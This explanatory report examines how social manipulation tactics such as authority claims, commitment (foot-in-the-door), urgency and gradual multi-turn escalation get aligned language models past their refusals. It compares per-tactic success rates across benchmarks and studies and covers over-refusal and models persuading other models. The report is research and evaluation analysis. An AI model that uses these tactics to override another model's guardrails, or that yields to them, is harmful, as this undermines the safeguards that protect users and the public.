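# Social manipulation of aligned language models and the limits of single safety scores

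## What social manipulation of a language model is, and how safety is tested

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their developers train them to help with most requests and to refuse some, such as requests for help planning a violent crime. Social manipulation is the attempt to talk a model out of a refusal with tactics people use on one another, such as claiming authority, flattering, setting a deadline, or asking for a small favour before a large one. It requires no programming skill and no access beyond the chat window.

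Developers and outside researchers test for this weakness and often report the result as a single number, the share of attempts that succeeded. How well that number predicts the next attempt, by a different person using a different approach, depends on how the model learned to refuse, what the testers tried and what they counted.

### How a model comes to refuse

After its initial training on a very large body of text, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore train it further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, and a model trained this way is called an aligned model. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. In a variant, another model makes the choice. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues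 (2024) describe the result of this further training as a "refusal mechanism", by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

The model learns to respond to how a request is worded, so rewording it can change the outcome even when the request is for the same thing. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put requests about violent crime to eight models, first plainly and then in various disguises. The models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of the plain requests (equivalent to 3 in 192) and 16.67% of the disguised ones. They attribute the increase to the models failing to recognise the requests once they were disguised.

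A deployed product adds further layers of defence. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts defences by where they act: filters on the user's input, standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation, training, intervention during generation, and filters on the finished answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar set of defences for the company's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, including trained refusals, separate classifiers around the model, and offline detection of abuse. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company switches off the production filters when it tests for jailbreaks. Failure rates from such tests therefore apply only to the model itself, and a user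 of the finished product would normally find it harder to get the same answers.

Models can also refuse legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". A model that refused everything would pass every test of harmful requests, so testers need to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* cites a score of 99.78% on harmful requests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which leaves little room to measure improvement on that test. It also cites a refusal rate of 0.23% on harmless requests, up from 0.05% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5.

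Social manipulation makes this trade-off difficult. A nurse and someone pretending to be a nurse may type the same sentence about their job, and the model usually cannot check whether it is true. Training the model to ignore such claims would protect against the impostor but make it less helpful to the nurse.

### Jailbreaks, and the place of social manipulation among them

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets an aligned model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Xu and colleagues write this as a short formula. Take a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to it and sends the result, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. If the model's answer is $R$, the jailbreak succeeds when

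$$\text{Judge}(R, P_{harm}) = \text{true}.$$

The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. It compares the answer with the original request and never sees the transformed one, because the transformation may hide what the attacker wanted.

Attacks vary mostly in $T$. With optimised text, a program searches through strings of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely. With ciphers and encodings, the attacker writes the request in a form that safety training may not have covered. With indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent (a model that can use tools) reads them while working for somebody else. OpenAI tests for indirect prompt injection separately from jailbreaks.

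In social manipulation, the request stays in ordinary language, and $T$ adds a social reason to comply. Each kind of social cue, such as claimed authority or a small first request, is a tactic. *JailBound* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreaks, similarly lists persuasion and deception separately from fictional scenarios, requests split into fragments, and templates that force the answer to open with an agreeable phrase.

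The categories overlap. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, includes a family called social engineering, because a planted instruction can claim authority just as a user can. The survey classifies these claims by form, so a claim of authority in prose counts as social engineering, while the same claim made through tags or special formatting belongs to a different category. This rule is workable for jailbreaks too.

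### Two other things called manipulation

A model can also give in to a user without producing a forbidden answer. If a user wrongly insists that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067 and the model agrees, it has failed at honesty. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, separates the two kinds of failure in one of its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a model. It lists tests of harmful requests under "safeguards and harmlessness" and tests of false premises under "honesty".

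Models can also manipulate people, flattering or misleading them to change what they believe or do. They can use the same tactics that people use on models. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) studies a related case, in which models persuade, deceive or coerce other models. This report considers only cases in which someone manipulates a model into breaking a rule.

### The persuasion family

Several research groups have tried to classify the tactics. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sorted jailbreaks into seven families by how they work: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation (telling the model it is running in an unrestricted mode), persuasion, overload of the model's attention, encoding, conflicting goals, and "data poisoning", by which they mean corrupting the conversation itself with false premises or gradual escalation. For persuasion, they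 condensed a 2024 list of forty techniques by Zeng and colleagues into six categories. The illustrations below come from everyday life and involve no model.

- Logic, evidence and numbers. The request arrives with reasons or figures that make it look rational. A teenager argues for a later bedtime with a chart of when everyone else in the class goes to sleep.
- Authority and norms. The speaker cites an expert, an institution or a rule, real or made up. A dinner guest announces that a famous chef always serves this dish with more butter.
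- Emotion, reciprocity and commitment. Praise, sympathy or past cooperation creates a sense of obligation. A neighbour admires the garden, recalls having watered it all summer, and asks to borrow the lawnmower.
- Repetition. A child asks for ice cream a fifth time, in the same words.
- Urgency and scarcity. A shop assistant mentions that the sale ends tonight and that this is the last one in blue.
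- Manipulation and coercion. A hotel guest hints at a bad review unless he can check out late.

Other researchers define these categories differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* excludes plain factual argument and ordinary politeness from persuasion, and classes threats as coercion, so it might exclude both the chart and the bad review. Giarrusso and colleagues classify a user's claim to be an administrator as privilege escalation, whereas *SoK: PIAtlas* counts it as a claim of authority. Giarrusso and colleagues also classify gradual escalation from an innocent opening as data poisoning, though it resembles the way salespeople ask for a small favour first. Under the definition used here, both the administrator claim and gradual escalation are social manipulation when they come in ordinary language. A success rate for "persuasion" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these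 cases it includes.

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested the seven attack families by asking 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, for two hours each. The students produced 1,364 conversations, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them. They used persuasion in 250 conversations, of which 36 succeeded (14.4%). When they asked directly, without any technique, 7 of 110 succeeded (6.4%). Success rates for the seven families ranged from 9.4% for encoding to 17.2% for data poisoning.

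Attempts that used persuasion succeeded roughly twice as often as plain requests, but this is weak evidence that persuasion caused the difference. Most conversations mixed several techniques, the students chose when to use each one, and the goals ranged from eliciting biased remarks to extracting a hidden word. Minerva-7B is also far smaller than the models behind the big commercial chatbots.

### Attack success rate

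All these percentages are attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as having obtained the forbidden answer or action:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{failures of the model}}{\text{attempts}}.$$

Suppose that a museum's chatbot must not reveal the answer to the weekly quiz, and that five visitors each try once (the outcomes are invented):

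1. Flattery: the chatbot refuses.
2. Claimed authority: it gives the answer.
3. Urgency: it refuses.
4. Repetition: it refuses.
5. A small first request: it gives the answer.

The model failed in two of five attempts, so the attack success rate is 40%. Developers often report the complement, which is the share of attempts the model resisted. OpenAI's refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra implies an attack success rate of at most 8.5%, since an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless to the attacker.

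Judging whether the tactics caused the 40% requires knowing how often visitors get the answer by just asking. If two in five do, the tactics may have added nothing. Maple and colleagues built their benchmark around this comparison. Across all their models and topics, plain requests drew unsafe answers 11.08% of the time and disguised requests 18.65%. The second figure is the attack success rate, but the attacks account for only 7.57 percentage points of it. Studies also disagree on what counts as a success, and judges make mistakes, so rates from different studies can seldom be compared directly.

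### Benchmarks, red-teaming and diagnostic tests

A fixed benchmark is a set list of requests that testers send to every model and score by the same rules. Because the requests are the same, testers can directly compare a model that fails on 5% of them with one that fails on 15%. Benchmarks become less useful over time because developers can train on public requests, and once new models pass nearly everything, testers can no longer use the list to tell them apart. OpenAI has moved to harder sets because its older standard tests had become, in its words, "relatively saturated".

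In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker, searching for failures and adapting to what they see. The Rome students were a red team. OpenAI also uses programs, which read each answer and adjust their strategy over several turns. This makes the test multi-turn, whereas a single-turn test consists of one message. When the attacker has ten attempts, Astra passes only if it withstands all ten. Red-teaming can find failures that nobody had thought to list, but how many it finds depends on the attackers' skill and patience as well as on the model.

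A diagnostic test varies one factor at a time to find which factor causes failure, and by how much. In the museum example, a tester would send the quiz question with a claim to be on the staff, then send a matched control, which is as similar as possible but omits the claim. The lift is the difference in compliance between the two, in percentage points. The paired design of Maple and colleagues is partly diagnostic because it compares the same request with and without a disguise. But a disguise such as a role-play template changes a message's length, tone and apparent purpose together, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered.

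### The standard benchmarks, from 2024 to now

HarmBench was one of two benchmarks from 2024 that set the pattern for safety testing. Mazeika and colleagues, who built it, found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. They showed that one neglected setting, how long an answer testers let the model generate, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench keeps such settings constant. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked uniformly well, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. HarmBench is a fixed list of behaviours, but it was built to compare automated red-teaming methods, so benchmarks and red-teaming were never clearly separate.

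*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) offers a smaller set of 100 harmful behaviours, a public leaderboard, and an open archive of jailbreak prompts that worked. It also pairs each harmful behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a charity fraud with a request to describe businesses that committed charity fraud. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the topic, so the benchmark can also test for over-refusal.

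Both are now mainly of historical interest, and nothing has fully replaced them. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) still describes safety evaluation as fragmented. The large developers run their own private tests and publish the results in system cards, where they increasingly report the scores separately. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

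The most developed public effort is the benchmark of Maple and colleagues, released in October 2026 by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. It uses 264 plain requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and transforms them with twelve attacks that MLCommons keeps secret so that developers cannot train against them. It tests only single messages, not conversations or agents, and all eight models tested have openly published weights, so GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models are absent. Maple and colleagues publish rates by kind of attack, such as 35.7% for role-play and templates, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding tricks and several other kinds. They give no rate for "Content Framing & Deception", which is, judging by its name, the category closest to social manipulation, because they found a limitation in their automated judge and left that attack out of the count.

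## How much one persuasive message changes the answer

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues compared persuasive messages with matched controls in 126,000 conversations with three commercial models (*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, PNAS, May 2026). The models complied in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of the persuasive ones, an increase of 16 percentage points. The result is solid for the messages they tested, but its implications for other messages are much less clear.

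### Cialdini's seven principles

One of the authors is Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist who sorted the ways people win agreement into seven principles of persuasion:

- Authority: people defer to experts and officials.
- Commitment: people who have agreed to something small tend to agree to something larger of the same kind. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique.
- Liking: people help those who praise them or resemble them.
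- Reciprocity: people return favours.
- Scarcity: people want what is rare or about to run out, including time.
- Social proof: people do what they believe others like them are doing.
- Unity: people favour those who share an identity with them, such as a family or a nationality.

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that these cues work on people. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), a preliminary version of the PNAS study, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment in which nurses followed improper medical orders more often when the caller claimed to be a physician. The researchers predicted that models trained on human writing would react to the same cues.

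### The experiment step by step

In every conversation in the PNAS study, Meincke and colleagues asked a model how to make a regulated substance. To choose the substances, they started from the US federal drug schedules and an official list of regulated chemicals, and grouped the candidates by pharmacological type. They then ran a pilot on every candidate and, from those that models sometimes refused and sometimes explained, selected one of each type: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor chemical.

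Each principle has a treatment prompt, which contains the cue, and a matched control of similar length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for example, the same request comes from a famous scientist in the treatment and from a stranger in the control.

They sent these prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 mini from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. All three ran with reasoning switched on, which means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The number of conversations is the product of all the factors:

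$$3 \text{ models} \times 6 \text{ substances} \times 7 \text{ principles} \times 2 \text{ prompt types} \times 500 = 126{,}000.$$

The 500 repetitions are necessary because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. Together, they show fairly precisely how often the model answers for that substance and wording.

Newer models often give part of an answer and withhold the rest, so Meincke and colleagues rated compliance at three levels. A refusal is no compliance. An answer that names ingredients but withholds details such as quantities or temperatures is partial compliance. An answer that sets out a substantive procedure with such details is full compliance, though this rating does not establish that the procedure would work.

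The headline rates combine two of these levels. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the 35.3% covers compliance "in some capacity", which includes partial answers. If any of these answers were partial, the share of conversations that produced a complete procedure was below 35.3%.

A language model rated the conversations, and two people independently rated a random sample to validate its ratings. Dolan puts the sample at 70 conversations. The human and machine ratings had a correlation of about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect, which Meincke and colleagues call strong agreement. This is reasonable evidence that the model ranks answers roughly as people would. However, a model that was consistently too lenient could still correlate well with the human raters. That would inflate both the treatment and control rates, though it would probably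 distort the 16-point difference between them less than either rate alone. It would be more serious if the model made different mistakes on treatment and control answers. The sample is too small to rule this out for any one principle, because its 70 conversations were drawn from 252 combinations of model, substance, principle and prompt type.

### The results for each principle

Each row below pools 18,000 conversations across the three models and six substances. The lifts for the individual principles come from rates rounded to whole percentages.

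| Principle | Control | Treatment | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16.0 |

The average lift across the seven principles was 16 points, but only social proof came within five points of that. Four principles produced lifts of 10 points or less, while commitment produced more than twice the average. Commitment accounted for about a third of the total, and without it the mean lift would be about 12 points. A developer who expected every persuasive message to add 16 points would overestimate the effect of flattery by a factor of two and badly underestimate the effect of a small first request.

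The rate for each principle is an average. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes one of the comparisons behind the unity average. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the question about the steroid 6% of the time when it came from a stranger and 66% of the time when it came from a family member. That increase of 60 percentage points is nearly three times the average for unity, but it is only one of 126 comparisons, and the magazine may have chosen it because it is extreme.

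The direction of the effect is much more consistent than its size. Meincke and colleagues made 21 comparisons between treatment and control, one for each principle on each model. All 21 lifts were positive, and 19 were statistically significant. With 3,000 conversations on each side, a difference of about three points is enough for significance, so a significant lift can still be small. But the pattern holds for models from three companies, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

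### Why 35% is not a real-world failure rate

The baseline of 35.3% depends on the choice of substances, so it is not a general rate at which these models explain how to make illegal drugs. Meincke and colleagues deliberately excluded substances that the models always refused to explain how to make and those that they always explained.

Choosing requests from the middle of the range, which the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with, makes the experiment more sensitive. If a model refuses a request every time, with or without the cue, the lift is zero, and the tester learns only that the cue was too weak for that request. If the model already complies with the control every time, the cue cannot raise the rate. Statisticians call these floor and ceiling effects.

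The 16-point increase applies only to borderline requests. For a request that the model refuses firmly, such as help with a weapon capable of mass casualties, the increase might be close to zero, or a cue might push some of those refusals into the borderline range. The experiment left out the firmest refusals, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities. Even among the six substances, baseline compliance varied widely. It was highest for the precursor chemical and lowest for the opioid and the stimulant, but persuasion raised it for all six.

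### What the controls hold constant

Compliance with the control prompts ranges from 19% for liking to 57% for social proof, even though all seven prompts cover the same six substances and were given to the same three models. If the controls were neutral, these rates should be about equal. The 38-point spread is larger than any of the seven lifts, and it comes entirely from differences in wording and format that were not supposed to be persuasive.

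Some of the reasons are visible in the prompts. The social-proof control already presents the question as normal for its setting, and the treatment adds a claim about what other people do. The scarcity pair uses a different message format from the other six. Both cues therefore start from a control rate above 50%, which leaves fewer refusals to overturn.

The ranking of the principles therefore depends on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or as multiples of their control rates. In percentage points, commitment comes first and unity second. As a multiple, unity comes first, roughly doubling its control rate from 23% to 45%, while commitment multiplies its own by about 1.8. Scarcity adds slightly more points than liking but has the smallest effect of all as a multiple.

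The unity pair is also hard to interpret because a stranger asks the question in the control and a relative asks it in the treatment. The 22-point lift might mean that the model becomes more compliant when a relative asks, but it might also mean that the model becomes more cautious with strangers, in which case part of the effect comes from the control. A third version that did not mention who was asking would help separate these explanations. The authority pair has the same weakness because its control also uses a stranger.

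The treatment and control prompts for commitment are the least closely matched of the seven pairs. The treatment includes an earlier exchange in which the model answers an easier question of the same kind, while the control contains only the request. Commitment has the largest of the seven effects, but this is not strictly the effect of one persuasive message. The comparison also can't show whether the model responds to its earlier agreement, to the topic of the earlier exchange, or to having already answered a question.

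A later experiment shows how much this can matter. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the reverse of the foot-in-the-door technique: the user makes a large request, the model refuses, and the user then asks for less. The smaller request was for a negative opinion about a type of institution, which is much milder than a drug recipe. Jordan compared three openings on nine models, including all three from the PNAS study. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were:

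| What came before the smaller request | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% |
| A harmless factual question, which the model answered | 0.3% |
| A larger request, which the model was meant to refuse | 13.8% |

The technique lowered compliance by 16 points compared with asking directly, but raised it by 13.5 points compared with a conversation that opened with a harmless question. Both figures are correct, so the direction of the effect depends on which control a researcher runs. Jordan found that the choice of control would change the conclusion for five of the nine models, and argues for using the direct request as the baseline.

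The harmless opening question lowered compliance on all nine models. If it also lowered compliance with requests about drugs, the measured commitment effect would be larger than 36 points against a control with an earlier exchange. The weakness in the design therefore does not necessarily exaggerate the result, but it leaves the cause uncertain.

### One wording for each principle

In the PNAS study, Meincke and colleagues tested only one way of expressing each principle, so flattery, for example, was tested with a single wording. Repeating a message 500 times shows how reliably a model responds to that wording, but not how it would respond to another. They report that the effects varied substantially with the wording of each principle, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking of the principles.

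The researchers' experience suggests that small changes to a message can alter its effect. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model became more likely to do something when the user claimed that a survey of people had recommended it, but not when the user cited a survey of AI systems, although both claims are social proof. They also said that newer models sometimes detect a tactic, and that compliance then drops sharply. In the liking condition, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up". The researchers had to make some cues less conspicuous for these models.

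The 16-point estimate therefore applies to cues that the researchers had adapted to get past this recognition. Cruder cues might have had no effect or a negative one, while a more patient attacker might have found more effective cues. The study used only English prompts, so it doesn't show how the same cues work in other languages.

The choice of models limits the result further. Meincke and colleagues call the three "frontier reasoning models", but Haiku, mini and Flash are the companies' names for their smaller, cheaper models. The finding matters in practice because many people use these models, but it may not extend to the flagships. In Jordan's experiment, asking for less after a refusal raised compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's larger models, but lowered it on the company's smaller Haiku 4.5. The change on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash was too small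 to distinguish from chance.

Jordan's results also complicate the broader claim by Meincke and colleagues that language models are "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social influence much as people do. Asking for less after a refusal is a well-documented technique with people, but it produced no clear gain on any of the three models that had yielded to all seven of Cialdini's principles. The kind of request also mattered. When Jordan used requests from public benchmarks that the models had sometimes refused, many of which asked for something usable such as instructions or code, no model showed a significant gain, and compliance on Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. The two experiments used different requests and judges, so Jordan's results do not refute the PNAS result, but they suggest that researchers should test each technique on each family of models before assuming it works as it does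 on people.

### The preliminary study of 2025

Many people first heard of this research through a much larger result. In July 2025, Meincke and colleagues reported that persuasion had raised compliance by nearly 39 points, from 33.3% to 72.0%. They asked one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, persuasion principle and prompt type, or 28,000 in total.

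| Principle | Insult: control → treatment | Lift (points) | Lidocaine: control → treatment | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 40.5 | 4.7% → 95.2% | 90.5 |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100.0% | 81.2 | 0.7% → 100.0% | 99.3 |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 21.3 | 99.9% → 99.6% | −0.3 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 10.3 | 85.4% → 92.3% | 6.9 |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 71.9 | 47.9% → 77.0% | 29.1 |
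| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 5.4 | 1.0% → 17.5% | 16.5 |
| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 44.4 | 29.6% → 54.2% | 24.6 |
| All seven | 28.1% → 67.4% | 39.3 | 38.5% → 76.5% | 38.0 |

In the lidocaine tests, the model answered the bare question, which was the control for commitment, 0.7% of the time. It answered 99.9% of the time in the control for liking, which surrounded the question with friendly remarks but did not praise the model. The researchers had intended this small talk to be neutral, but it changed the outcome about as much as the strongest persuasion did. Because compliance was already near 100%, adding praise could hardly raise it, so the lift of −0.3 for liking is not evidence of whether praise works.

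The lift was 39 points in 2025 and 16 points in 2026, but the difference does not necessarily mean that models became less than half as persuadable. Meincke and colleagues offer two reasons for the smaller figure. The earlier model was small and had no reasoning step, and the earlier study included the insult, an easier request. The first reason is plausible, but the second explains little by itself because the 2025 lift was almost the same for the insult as for lidocaine.

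The 2026 study also added a middle category for partial answers to the judge's original yes or no. The researchers wrote new prompts and chose the substances by a systematic procedure. The effect had already shrunk in 2025 when they added three insults and two drugs, with an average lift of 28.4 points across 70,000 further conversations with the same model. So part of the gap between 39 and 16 points may come from the two requests used in the first experiment.

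A pilot with GPT-4o, the larger version of the same model, is a cleaner comparison because Meincke and colleagues changed only the model that answered. Seven requests and seven principles gave 49 cases. GPT-4o complied with every control prompt in 12 of them, and in 10 it never complied, with or without persuasion. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. The other 22 cases could not have shown an increase, so the average increase across all 49 was at most about 6 percentage points. The same prompts had a far larger effect on GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o was not necessarily safer, since in 12 cases it complied without any persuasion.

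### Do models have persuasive fingerprints?

If each model responds differently to the seven principles, testers could describe each one with a profile instead of an average. Interest in such profiles grew out of work on automated persuasion. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted 40 persuasion techniques into 13 strategies and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests with them. The rewritten requests succeeded more than 92% of the time within ten trials on Llama 2 7b Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now obsolete.

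In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to Cialdini's principles. They had a language model without safety training rewrite 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, seven times each, once per principle. They sent the originals and the rewrites to six open-weight models. An attack counted as successful if at least one of the seven rewrites obtained a harmful answer.

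That scoring rule gives persuasion seven attempts and the plain request one. Some of the increase would appear even if the rewrites were no better than the originals. If a plain request succeeds with probability $p$, and repeated attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^7.$$

This formula gives an upper limit when applied to a model's average rate, because requests differ in difficulty and repeating the hardest ones achieves little. The fourth column of the table shows the limit for each model. The last two columns show which principles drew the most and the least informative harmful answers.

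| Model | Plain request, one attempt | Any of seven rewrites | Limit for seven plain attempts | Strongest principle | Weakest principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 78% | Scarcity | Reciprocity |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10% | Scarcity | Reciprocity |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79% | Scarcity | Authority |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 14% | Authority | Reciprocity |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81% | Unity | Reciprocity |
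| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5% | Authority | Reciprocity |

For Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, the rewrites succeeded at least twice as often as seven plain attempts could have. Rewriting clearly helped with these models, but without matched controls it is impossible to tell whether the social cue or just the change of wording was responsible. For Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, extra attempts alone might explain the increase.

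Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues calculated their reported gains of "approximately 56% to 97%" by dividing each increase in success rate by the success rate of the rewrites, so the figures are not percentage points. Phi-4 has the largest gain by this measure, 97%, though its success rate rose by about 29 points. Vicuna's rose by 52 points, a gain of 73%.

They also scored how much harmful information the answers contained, from 0 to 1, and the effect looks smaller by this measure. On Llama 3, the rewrites succeeded for 45.8% of requests, but the average information score was only 0.079. Many of the answers that counted as successes probably gave an attacker little of value.

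The profiles differ between models. Authority was the strongest principle on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 and the weakest on Llama 3. Scarcity came first on three models and second to last on Phi-4. But these rankings depend on how well one rewriting model expressed each principle, and they come from one set of requests. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. It is uncertain whether the rankings reflect the models or the prompts until someone repeats the test with other wordings and finds the same order.

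The results agree with the PNAS study about reciprocity, which was weakest on five of the six models and tied for the smallest lift in the later experiment. They disagree about commitment, which had by far the largest effect in the PNAS study but ranked fifth or sixth of seven on every model here. This is probably because a single rewritten message can only appeal to consistency in words, whereas in the PNAS study the model had answered a related question earlier in the conversation.

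## How pressure over a long conversation changes the answer

The commitment test of Meincke and colleagues was already a very short conversation. Measured attack success rates are usually higher in tests that give the attacker a whole conversation than in single-message tests, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points. But the rate falls for a few models, and some of the increase comes from giving the attacker more chances.

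### What a conversation adds

Each time the user sends a message, the model receives the whole conversation so far and writes the next answer as a continuation of it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a comparison of multi-turn attacks, write this as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}).$$

Here $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $H_{t-1}$ is everything both sides wrote before it, and $r_t$ is model $M$'s answer. $H$ is empty in a single-turn test, but in a multi-turn test the attacker writes half of it and influences the rest.

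A model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can use the early turns to establish a harmless-looking context and get the model to accept certain assumptions, which makes it less likely to refuse the real request later. Consistency can also work against the attacker. Jordan suggests that a model that has refused something will go on refusing anything the same refusal covers. If it has declined to write a set of instructions, it will probably decline a shorter set too, but a model that has declined to state an opinion as fact can still offer it as an opinion without contradicting itself. Jordan inferred this from the models' behaviour and presents it as only one plausible explanation.

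An attacker can also spread a harmful purpose across several messages that each look fairly harmless alone, as *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes. Similarly, a child might work out what her birthday present is by asking how big the box is, whether the present needs batteries and which shop it came from, even though no single answer gives it away.

Finally, the attacker can react to each refusal. Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, had one model play a user who wanted an argumentative essay, for example one denying climate change. The target models refused when asked directly. Over five turns, the simulated user persuaded models to write the essays, using ordinary arguments such as comparisons with other AI systems and appeals to intellectual duty. It chose these arguments itself,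 and they worked even when the target was another copy of the same model.

People wrote multi-turn jailbreaks by hand before programs generated them. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which human-written multi-turn jailbreaks succeeded more than 70% of the time.

### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

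In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang, both of Cisco, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Cisco had earlier tested open-weight models with its own tool, AI Defense, and found multi-turn attacks two to ten times as successful as single-turn ones, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, and Conley and Chang advise buyers to obtain multi-turn test results before they deploy a model.

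Each model received 2,006 prompts in the single-turn test, or 30,090 in total. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, about 97 conversations per model on average. The attacker could adapt from turn to turn, using strategies such as role-play, reframing a refused request, and Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Both tests were run on the models without the filters of a finished product.

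The judge is the weakest part of the design. Conley and Chang reused success labels from Cisco's own evaluation process without rechecking them. They don't explain how much of the labelling was automatic or how often human reviewers agreed with it.

The table shows nine of the 15 models. The single-turn rates for Amazon's Nova models are calculated as the multi-turn rate minus the reported change.

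| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
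| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The single-message and conversation tests rank the models differently. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost equal failure rates on single messages, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 in conversation. Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of the single messages but had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models in conversation. A buyer who looked only at the single-message results would have ranked it well below GPT-5.4.

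Small differences in the multi-turn rates are less reliable. The five Claude models ranged from 11.16% to 16.20%, but each rate comes from roughly 97 conversations, and attacks within one conversation are not independent. Conley and Chang calculated their margins of error as if every attack were independent, so the margins are probably too narrow.

### Why some models do better in conversation

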